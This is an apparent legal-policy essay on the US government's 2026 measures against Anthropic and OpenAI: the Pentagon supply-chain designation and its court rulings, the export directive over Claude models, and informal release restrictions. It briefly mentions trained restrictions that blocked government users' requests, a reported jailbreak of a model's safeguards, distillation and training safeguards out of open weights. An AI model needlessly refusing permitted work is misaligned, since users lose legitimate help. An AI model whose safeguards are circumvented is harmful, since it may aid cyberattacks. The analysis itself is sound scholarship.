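At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred military contractors from buying Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

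Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3 under two procurement laws, one from 2010 and one from 2018. He relied on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, an under secretary, described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

Civilian agencies quickly obeyed Trump, with the Treasury and the State Department dropping Claude within days. One of Anthropic's business partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried. The company estimated that the full sanctions would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. EFF put the likely loss at hundreds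 of millions. A court suspended the sanctions within a month, so there was little chance to test either estimate.

### What a government customer may do

The government may choose its suppliers and set terms for what it buys, as other customers do, and nobody in the case argued that the First Amendment requires the Pentagon to buy Claude. But the government may not use its contracts to punish a supplier for protected speech.

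The leading case is *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996). Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a county in Kansas and criticised its commissioners at meetings and in the local press. They ended his contract. The Supreme Court held 7–2 that the First Amendment protects contractors from retaliation for their speech, even if the government could have ended the contract without a reason. Judges must apply *Pickering* balancing, named after an earlier case about a schoolteacher, which weighs the contractor's interest in speaking against the government's interests as a customer. They must also give the government some deference. The Court did not decide whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same protection.

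A plaintiff in a retaliation case must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government responded with something serious enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same thing anyway, but proving that it could have is not enough.

The last part of the test decides most disputes over contracts, because a supplier that argues with the government has usually also refused to do something. The supplier will say that the government objected to its argument, while the government will say that it objected only to the refusal.

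### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that law there. It challenged everything else before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. It argued to her that the government had imposed the sanctions in retaliation for speech and without a hearing, that Hegseth had misused the 2010 law, and that Trump had exceeded his powers.

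Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the sanctions on March 26 but put it on hold for seven days so the government could appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). In the *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude but concluded that officials had probably broken the law by going further. Her order restored the situation as it stood on February 27 and left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means.

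On August 27, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on all its main claims except the one about Trump's powers. The government had argued that a contract negotiation involves no speech. She replied that Anthropic had spoken publicly about a matter of great public concern, and that the Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument in *Vullo*, where New York had targeted the NRA through its insurance business.

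Lin's best evidence of motive was Michael's memo, in which he wrote that the risk from Anthropic grew partly because the company was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also noted that nobody had called Anthropic a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, although the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years. The government kept negotiating with the company after designating it, and later discussed working with it on its Mythos model, which officials wouldn't usually do with a suspected saboteur.

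The government insisted that it would have imposed the sanctions even if Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's contract term in private. Lin rejected this, partly because the government's lawyers had said in a later filing that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. She took that as a concession that Anthropic would have been sanctioned even if it had accepted the term. This part of her reasoning is weak, because Hegseth had told Anthropic three days before the sanctions that it could avoid them by accepting.

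Lin thought *Pickering* balancing did not apply, because the government had acted as a sovereign rather than a customer. She seems right about the ban on commercial activity, since an ordinary customer can't order other companies to stop dealing with a supplier. She added that Anthropic would win even if *Pickering* applied.

### The national-security defence

Michael's main argument for the designation was that the military would be relying on a "black box" that Anthropic could alter or disable during a war. He was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to press reports in the court record, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the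 sanctions, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Lin found no evidence in the record that Anthropic could interfere with a model once the Pentagon had it. A deployed Claude model does not change on its own, and Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before using it.

The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with the military's AI supply during a conflict. On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1.

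In his majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had sometimes stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin had played down one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic soon fixed the problem. Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but noted that the Pentagon will want new versions of Claude and that Anthropic decides how to train them.

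The wording of the two procurement laws also helps explain the different results. The 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its function. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean simply skilful control, which made Anthropic's motives irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive sabotage. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

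Katsas agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion was serious, but he disagreed about the cause. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) sets out the timeline he pointed to. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a large contract. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only after he had definitively refused the contract term.

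The timeline doesn't settle the matter, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the Pentagon's position in the same public statement. Katsas explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, since a customer who can't get the terms it wants will often go elsewhere. His explanation accounts less well for Michael's complaints about the press, and it does not explain why contractors were ordered to end unrelated business with Anthropic. But that order was at issue in Lin's case, not his.

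Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Anthropic had offered to do more or less that by helping the Pentagon find a replacement. The uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, which Lin's orders always allowed the Pentagon to do.

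### Where the litigation stands

The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's judgment set aside the designation under the 2010 law, and it also covers Trump's order to civilian agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of the 2010 law.

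Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. He counts three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed earlier rulings that favored the executive branch. The government's appeal against the March injunction is in the Ninth Circuit, which paused it at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Neither case has reached the Supreme Court.

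### Would the Pentagon's demand have compelled speech?

In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, Cornell law student Doğa Özden says he thinks Anthropic overlooked a second First Amendment argument, based on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). In that case, the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not require a designer to make wedding websites for same-sex couples, because the sites would express a message she rejected. Özden compares those websites to Claude, because Anthropic sets out values in a long constitution and trains the model to follow it. To satisfy the Pentagon, he argues, the company would have had to write different values and train a new model on them.

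Özden sees expression in Claude's constitution and in the judgments staff make during training, such as deciding when a model has become too preachy. He treats the weights as the finished work, like the website in *303 Creative*. EFF and its allies had made a related argument about Claude's answers. Özden prefers his own because it would protect a company even if the government took the retrained weights and ran the model itself.

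Özden's argument has a factual problem. Lin found that the two limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's systems, so the company could have removed them by deleting two sentences from a contract, without retraining anything. Katsas's description of restrictions built into Claude supports Özden better, but even then the Pentagon was trying to buy a model, whereas Colorado was enforcing a law against a designer who wanted to serve other customers. A customer does not normally compel speech by asking for something the seller won't make. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act comes much closer to compulsion, and Özden's argument would be strongest if Hegseth had carried it out.

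Özden himself says that Anthropic would still have to prove retaliation. He also worries that if Anthropic won, a law against training civilian robots to kill people might face strict scrutiny. Congress could avoid this by banning robots that kill rather than the training.

For open-weight developers, the most useful part of his argument is the claim that weights can express their maker's values. On this view, it doesn't matter that nobody can read the weights, because people learn the values by using the model. But the claim would be of little help with a model of protein structures, or with a language model released before its developer trained it to behave in any particular way. Anyone who downloads a model can also train its values away, although a book remains its author's speech even after someone defaces it.

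### The "woke AI" order and the law firms

Trump had already used procurement to influence the output of AI models. In July 2025 he signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts models. A supplier that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model.

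The order is easier to defend than the sanctions on Anthropic. Its terms are known in advance and apply to every supplier, and a company that sells the government a neutral model may sell everyone else whatever it likes. The government is entitled to want accurate answers from software its staff use. But "neutral" is a vague standard, and an official could use it to demand answers that flatter the President. Training a separate model is also expensive, so a company may give all its customers the version the government prefers. If the company publishes that model's weights, the government's preferences also affect people who have never dealt with a federal agency, though they can retrain the model.

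The sanctions more closely resemble the orders Trump signed against law firms in early 2025. He accused the firms of, among other things, representing his opponents and employing lawyers who had investigated him. He told agencies to suspend the firms' security clearances, restrict their access to federal buildings, and make government contractors disclose any business with them. The disclosure requirement threatened the firms' business with their clients, as Hegseth later threatened Anthropic's business with its customers.

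Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued over Trump's orders against them, and each won before a different federal judge in Washington. The government appealed. Paul Weiss instead promised $40 million of free legal work for causes that it and the administration both supported, and Trump withdrew his order against it. Eight more firms made deals without facing orders, and together the nine promised nearly $1 billion of free work.

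The law firms that settled employed some of the best litigators in the country and probably would have won. They settled because clients with business before the government might have left before a court ruled. An AI company is in a similar position, and its legal case would often be weaker because the government can nearly always blame a dispute with a supplier on something the supplier refused to do. In his orders against the law firms, Trump openly objected to whom they had represented.

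### If the Pentagon cared about published weights

The Anthropic rulings help show which uses of the Pentagon's buying power a court might accept. They don't decide whether weights are speech, because the speech in that case was what the company said about AI safety.

A term that keeps a purchased model private is the easiest to defend. If the Pentagon pays a developer to train a model on classified intelligence reports for its exclusive use, it can require the developer not to publish the weights, which might reveal some of the reports. The developer can still publish its other models. A term that barred publishing those too would be an unconstitutional condition if weights are speech, like a computing grant that forbids all publication.

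It would be more doubtful for the Pentagon to give extra points to bidders that have never released any weights. The Pentagon could say, correctly, that enemies study public models to find attacks that also work on private ones. But the preference would count against a company for publishing a small translation model that has nothing to do with the contract. If weights are speech, an existing supplier could rely on *Umbehr*, but the case might not protect a newcomer. Either would have to show that it lost the contract because of the missing points. If weights are not speech, a bidder could still challenge the preference under procurement law, which forbids requirements that restrict competition more than the agency's needs justify.

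The third possibility is that the Pentagon asks a supplier not to publish a model, the supplier publishes it anyway, and the Pentagon excludes the company from its supply chain. If weights are speech, the company has a strong retaliation case. Katsas could separate Anthropic's refusal of a contract term from its advocacy, but here the Pentagon would be excluding the company for the publication itself. The government could win only by showing that its interests as a customer outweighed the company's right to publish.

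If weights are not speech, the supplier would have to argue that the Pentagon was punishing it for defending the release in public. It would then face the same dispute over the Pentagon's motive as Anthropic. The court would probably be less sympathetic, because an official who wanted to exclude a developer could choose the 2018 law, and only the D.C. Circuit hears challenges under it.

The D.C. Circuit's broad reading of that law is also dangerous because an official could argue that published weights help enemies manipulate the Pentagon's copy of the same model, and that the developer's good intentions are irrelevant. The official would also have to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and buying a privately retrained version would be an obvious alternative. But this requirement may not restrain officials much, since Katsas accepted a "clean break" with Anthropic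 instead of a detailed inquiry into each use of Claude.

The Pentagon's complaints about Anthropic are also an argument for buying open models. A department that holds a model's weights can keep a version it likes, train away refusals and build its own successor, and the developer cannot stop it. Some developers restrict military use in their licenses, but these restrictions are no easier to enforce on a classified network than Anthropic's terms were. In November 2024 Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use its Llama models, although the Llama license otherwise prohibited military uses.

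### Developers with defence contracts

The companies with the most to lose are those that publish some weights and also sell to the Pentagon. OpenAI, Google and xAI have all released open-weight models. OpenAI won a Pentagon agreement in June 2025 and the other two followed in July, each with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. Microsoft, which publishes the Phi family of small models, is one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. For most of these companies, open models are a sideline. A company that refused an official's request to hold back a release would risk losing a valuable customer over a product it gives away.

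The official might not need to mention the contract. Under *Vullo*, judges should consider the context of a request, and even a polite request from the Pentagon now comes from a department that tried to ruin a supplier for refusing it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI noticed Anthropic's treatment, because it signed its own contract for classified work a day later. That is weak evidence of fear, since OpenAI also had a commercial reason to sign. Trade associations gave Lin better evidence when they told her their members feared similar treatment.

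Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the September ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Contractors that keep their disagreements private could lose a legal claim, because a company that refuses a request quietly has said little that the government could be punishing. Their silence would also make it harder for others to learn that the Pentagon had asked a company to withhold a model.

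A developer with no defence business is much harder to threaten in this way. Hegseth's ban covered commercial activity with Anthropic, and a contractor that downloads free weights may never deal with the developer. The Pentagon could still forbid contractors to use the model in Pentagon work. That would hurt a developer that hoped to sell them support or a hosted version, but it would matter much less to a university releasing a model.

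## June 2026: the export directive to Anthropic and the request to OpenAI

In June 2026 the Trump administration's Commerce Department issued a formal order under export law requiring Anthropic to keep Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from foreigners. Less than two weeks later, while those models were still offline, White House officials informally asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. All of these models were closed, so the two cases are better evidence of how a formal power can add force to an informal request than of what officials could do about published weights.

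### What the June 2 order says

Executive Order 14409 was supposed to make the review of advanced models voluntary and orderly. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. Because the tests are classified, a developer may have to ask the government whether its own model qualifies.

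The government has access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners". The developer works with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the government promises to protect the developer's confidential information.

News reports often described this as a 30-day review before public release. But Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order never defines a trusted partner and sets no limit on how long the partners may have a model to themselves. If the developer agreed, a model could stay with the government and a few favoured companies indefinitely.

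Section 3(c), the clause disclaiming any mandatory license, limits only Section 3. It seems to reassure open-weight developers because it mentions "publication" and "distribution", which are what they and their hosts do, but another part of the order preserves any powers that agencies have under other laws. The order also states that nobody can sue to enforce it. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law against a model ten days later without contradicting the order's text, although doing so certainly contradicted its tone.

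The president also gave up little by including the clause. As Just Security notes, he could not have created a licensing system without a statute to support it, and the order doesn't cite one. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a voluntary system has gaps if major developers decline to join.

### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, days after announcing the two models. Mythos 5 was its strongest model for cybersecurity, and Fable 5 was a version for the general public with more safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which imposed the license requirement.

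Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The department uses such letters to tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a license for particular transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent them fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually named specific customers, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and working for Anthropic.

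Because Anthropic could not separate out its foreign users, it disabled both models for everyone that evening. A mistake would have risked prosecution, since the letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that controls on the company's foreign employees could have excluded some of the researchers it needed to fix the problem.

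The two sides disagree about what that problem was. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reportedly told the government that researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

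Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much smaller problem. The company said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any jailbreak. Before launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a method that unlocked its cyber abilities in general.

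Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, supported Anthropic's version. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found that any risk it showed was also present in other public models, some of them Chinese, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026). The letter gave no details of the danger, and Anthropic said the government had described its evidence only orally. Officials may have known more than they disclosed, but there was little public evidence to support the directive.

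Anthropic did not object in principle to the government stopping a release. Amodei had written earlier that month that officials should be able to block a model if outside testing showed unacceptable risks. The company wanted such decisions to follow a law with clear standards, and it complained that the directive did not.

### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department had to show that letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as exporting it. When someone sends Fable a prompt, the model's weights stay on the company's servers and the user receives only an answer.

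Export law does cover some transfers inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But the rule requires a "release" of the technology, and the Harvard Law Review essay argues that a chat with Fable does not release it. The department said in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release, because the technology stays hidden. A Fable user never sees the weights or the source code.

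The department's past advice also favours Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department advised that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the controls already applied.

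The department's best answer involves distillation, in which a rival lab asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the responses. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. If enough responses can reproduce much of a model's ability, then giving access to the model resembles transferring it slowly. The Harvard essay compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. A skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work, but the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code.

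Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory. Export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself be technology. That theory could justify controls on certain answers, but it fits the letter badly because the department named the two models rather than a category of output. To defend a ban on all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers, a point the two sides disputed.

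One of the two provisions the letter cited is also a poor fit for a worldwide requirement, because it concerns the risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in particular countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for that worry, but finds no precedent for using the provision to impose a requirement worldwide, which would cover even a student in Canada with no link to those agencies. The other provision, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, is broader and supports the department's case better, though the department would still have to show that there was an export.

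Not all export lawyers side with Anthropic. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the case that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that an official who fears a jailbreak should stop the exports first and argue about the technical merits later. Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, but he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Anthropic's side seems stronger now that the text is known.

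The department lifted the restrictions before any court ruled on them. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work had "yielded significant progress". His letter allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5, but did not mention Fable 5. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30 after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

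The more dangerous model, Mythos, thus came back first. That order is easier to explain if officials cared mainly about knowing who the users were than if the jailbreak of Fable was the emergency, since Mythos could go to a short list of infrastructure operators and Fable was for everyone.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the White House since before Anthropic's shutdown. In the last week of June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release the model only to government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

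OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discussed the release with Lutnick on June 24. Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. That day Altman told employees that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes this more mildly, saying the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI said it was going along because this was the "strongest path to broader availability". But it said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default",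 because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks.

Altman was blunter in a social media post quoted by the Center for American Progress. He called the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch that day. OpenAI's executives also told reporters that the voluntary framework in the June 2 order did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

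During the preview, CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9, 13 days later than Altman had planned.

A White House official rejected the phrase "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited the clause in the June 2 order that disclaims any licensing requirement.

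Little more than a week later, CNBC reported that officials were choosing who could get early access to the newest and most powerful models. Anthropic had chosen the users of its Mythos models through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. Both partner lists now needed government approval, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). Quartz (2026) describes a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle that would make these choices centrally. The June 2 order had also called for a clearinghouse, but its job was to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

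The White House's denial is legally accurate, since no statute required OpenAI to wait. It is also more believable for general releases than for early access. The June 2 order provides for officials to help select trusted partners, and Altman had told his staff that officials were approving customers. An official could therefore truthfully say that the government does not approve releases, even while it was approving nearly everyone who had early access to a model.

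### Was the request a threat?

OpenAI did not sue. If it had, and a court had accepted that delaying the model restricted speech, the company would have had to use the factors from *NRA v. Vullo* to show that the request could reasonably be understood as a threat.

The wording of the request would not help OpenAI make a First Amendment claim. Nobody has published the request, and all the accounts suggest that officials asked politely. They also gave a reason unrelated to the viewpoints in the model's output.

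OpenAI would have a stronger argument on regulatory authority. The two White House offices that made the request don't issue licenses or fine companies, but Lutnick's department does, and Lutnick discussed the launch with Altman 12 days after signing the letter to Anthropic. A reasonable executive would see the White House's request and the conversation with Lutnick as connected.

OpenAI's statements show that it was reluctant to comply, but are less clear about whether it was afraid. It called compliance the strongest path to a broad release, so it presumably thought that refusing would lead to a slower one. It may have expected a directive like Anthropic's, or thought that two weeks of testing would calm officials and avoid an argument. OpenAI would be unlikely to admit to being afraid, much as Visa did not admit to fearing Sheriff Dart.

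Nobody has reported that an official mentioned consequences to OpenAI, but the government's defence of the Anthropic directive supports the argument that no official needed to. If Sacks is right, Anthropic refused a request, and the department responded by forcing Anthropic's two best models off the market. OpenAI then received a request about a model of similar capability while those models were still restricted. The Center for American Progress calls the use of export controls on Anthropic an implicit threat to every future frontier model. If instead Anthropic is right that the department acted over a trivial flaw, a competitor would have had even less idea how to avoid similar treatment.

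The government has two good replies. First, OpenAI was already cooperating before June 12, so the directive cannot fully explain why it cooperated. Second, officials are allowed to tell a company about a valid law that might apply to it. If the Commerce Department could lawfully have required a license for GPT-5.6, then a two-week preview was a gentler response to the same risk, and OpenAI may have welcomed the option.

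That second reply depends on whether using a hosted model is an export. If it isn't, the department had no such power, and OpenAI risked an unlawful order that could still have kept its model offline for weeks. The coercion claim would then look much stronger. But OpenAI would also have to show that officials were suppressing or punishing speech, a point Justice Jackson raised in *Vullo*. That part of its case would be weak, because officials delayed the whole model without objecting to any of its output. On the public record, OpenAI would probably lose.

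The directive to Anthropic was clearly coercive, because it was an order backed by criminal penalties. The dispute is instead over whether export law authorised the order and, if so, whether the First Amendment allows it.

### Licensing without a licensing law

Critics with quite different politics reached the same conclusion about these events. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes the result as a de facto licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute called the vetting of models "not voluntary at all", as quoted in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that officials were deciding company by company who could use the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

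Favouritism is the critics' most serious worry. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a trusted partner shortly before an election. Nothing in the June 2 order would prevent this. The administration had also been fighting Anthropic in court since March, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export directive. The Cato Institute shares EFF's complaint that the directive spared rivals' models. The request to OpenAI partly answers that complaint, because the administration then restricted a rival too, though with a request rather than an order like the one it gave Anthropic.

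Others thought the risk justified intervention. Mythos could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them, and a government that learned of a way around such a model's safeguards would be negligent to do nothing. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, told Axios that government involvement was "super important" if officials could balance safety with access (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)). In the same article, Mark Pincus, an investor in both companies, supported clear regulation but said "it's hard to build when there's a moving target."

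These positions overlap, since most people on either side wanted published rules. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, observes that the government has no standard way to evaluate a security problem in a model and no proportionate remedy, so it falls back on emergency export controls and closed-door pressure. But Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, warned that labs could game a benchmark.

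"De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6. Officials examined the model, limited its users and, by one account, cleared it, and OpenAI had reason to fear the consequences of launching without their approval. But launching without permission is an offence in a real licensing system, and nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had said no. It could have launched on June 26 anyway, and Lutnick might not have sent a letter, or a court might have stopped him.

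A real licensing system would also have given OpenAI protections that the request did not. An applicant for a license normally knows the standard and can challenge a refusal, whereas OpenAI had only Altman's conversation with Lutnick. A company with good access to the administration may prefer the informal approach, and Just Security suggests that large AI companies could gain from a system in which they and the White House choose the trusted partners together. Such an approach would suit a small developer much less.

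### Export rules and published weights

Anthropic's best argument would be that foreigners received only answers from its model. An open-weight developer could not argue this, because people who download weights receive the model itself. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology.

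The developer could argue instead that export law exempts published material. Section 734.7 of the export regulations excludes unclassified software and technology that the public can get without restrictions on sharing them further, for example from an open website. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have used this exemption too. That would have been hard to argue, because the public could use Fable but nobody outside the company had a copy. The exemption fits a model on Hugging Face far better.

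Some releases would fit it less well. Meta gave the first LLaMA only to approved researchers, and weights that a company shares with selected people on condition that they keep them private are not published in this sense. A developer whose license limits who may redistribute the weights might also have trouble. Releasing weights without such conditions would be safest, at least under export law.

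If a developer received a letter like Anthropic's a few days before it planned to publish a model, the weights would still be private, so the exemption would not yet cover them. Posting the weights online would send them abroad, and the developer could not keep foreigners from downloading a public file. A requirement to get a license before any foreign person receives the weights would therefore amount to a ban on publishing them.

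The developer would answer that publishing the weights takes them outside the rules, so it needs no license. The department would say that the exemption covers only what is already public. No court appears to have decided this for weights, but the history of encryption rules favours the developer. In the 1990s the government expressly denied encryption software the exemption for published material, which is why Daniel Bernstein needed a license to post his code. That rule would have been pointless if officials could already require a license for anything not yet public.

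The department could write a similar exception for weights. Mayer Brown suggests that officials publish a control in a temporary category of the export list once they have identified the technical features that concern them. The firm was writing about hosted models, but developers of open models would benefit even more from knowing the threshold in advance, because they can't withdraw a model that turns out to exceed it. The department would have to reverse its recent policy, since even the Biden-era rule on weights let developers publish them openly without a license.

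If weights are speech, a letter sent before publication would also raise the prior-restraint problem from the encryption cases. The letter to Anthropic included no standard for granting a license, which is worse than the vague standard the Ninth Circuit objected to. If weights are not speech, the developer would have to argue that the department had exceeded its statutory powers, as Legion did. Even that argument would face obstacles, because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the ordinary law on challenging agencies in court.

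Few developers would want to test any of this, because publishing in defiance of the letter could lead to prosecution and could not be undone if a court later sided with the government. A developer would probably comply at once, as Anthropic did. But when Anthropic complied, hundreds of millions of people lost something they had been able to use, and within two weeks a customer had sued and security experts had called the decision foolish. If a developer cancelled an unannounced release, nobody outside would notice.

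The reason for the Anthropic directive would also be a poor standard for open-weight models. Officials acted because someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anyone can train the safeguards out of an open-weight model, so if a jailbreak is enough to justify withdrawal, no capable open-weight model could be published. A sensible test would compare what the model can do without safeguards with what models that people can already download can do.

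A request like the one to OpenAI could work for an open model if the developer ran the preview on its own servers. Selected companies could use the model for two weeks to find and patch flaws in their software, and the developer would then publish the weights. Giving 20 partners the weights themselves would be riskier because they could leak, as the weights of Meta's LLaMA did. Officials would probably want longer than two weeks, though, because they could not reverse the release.

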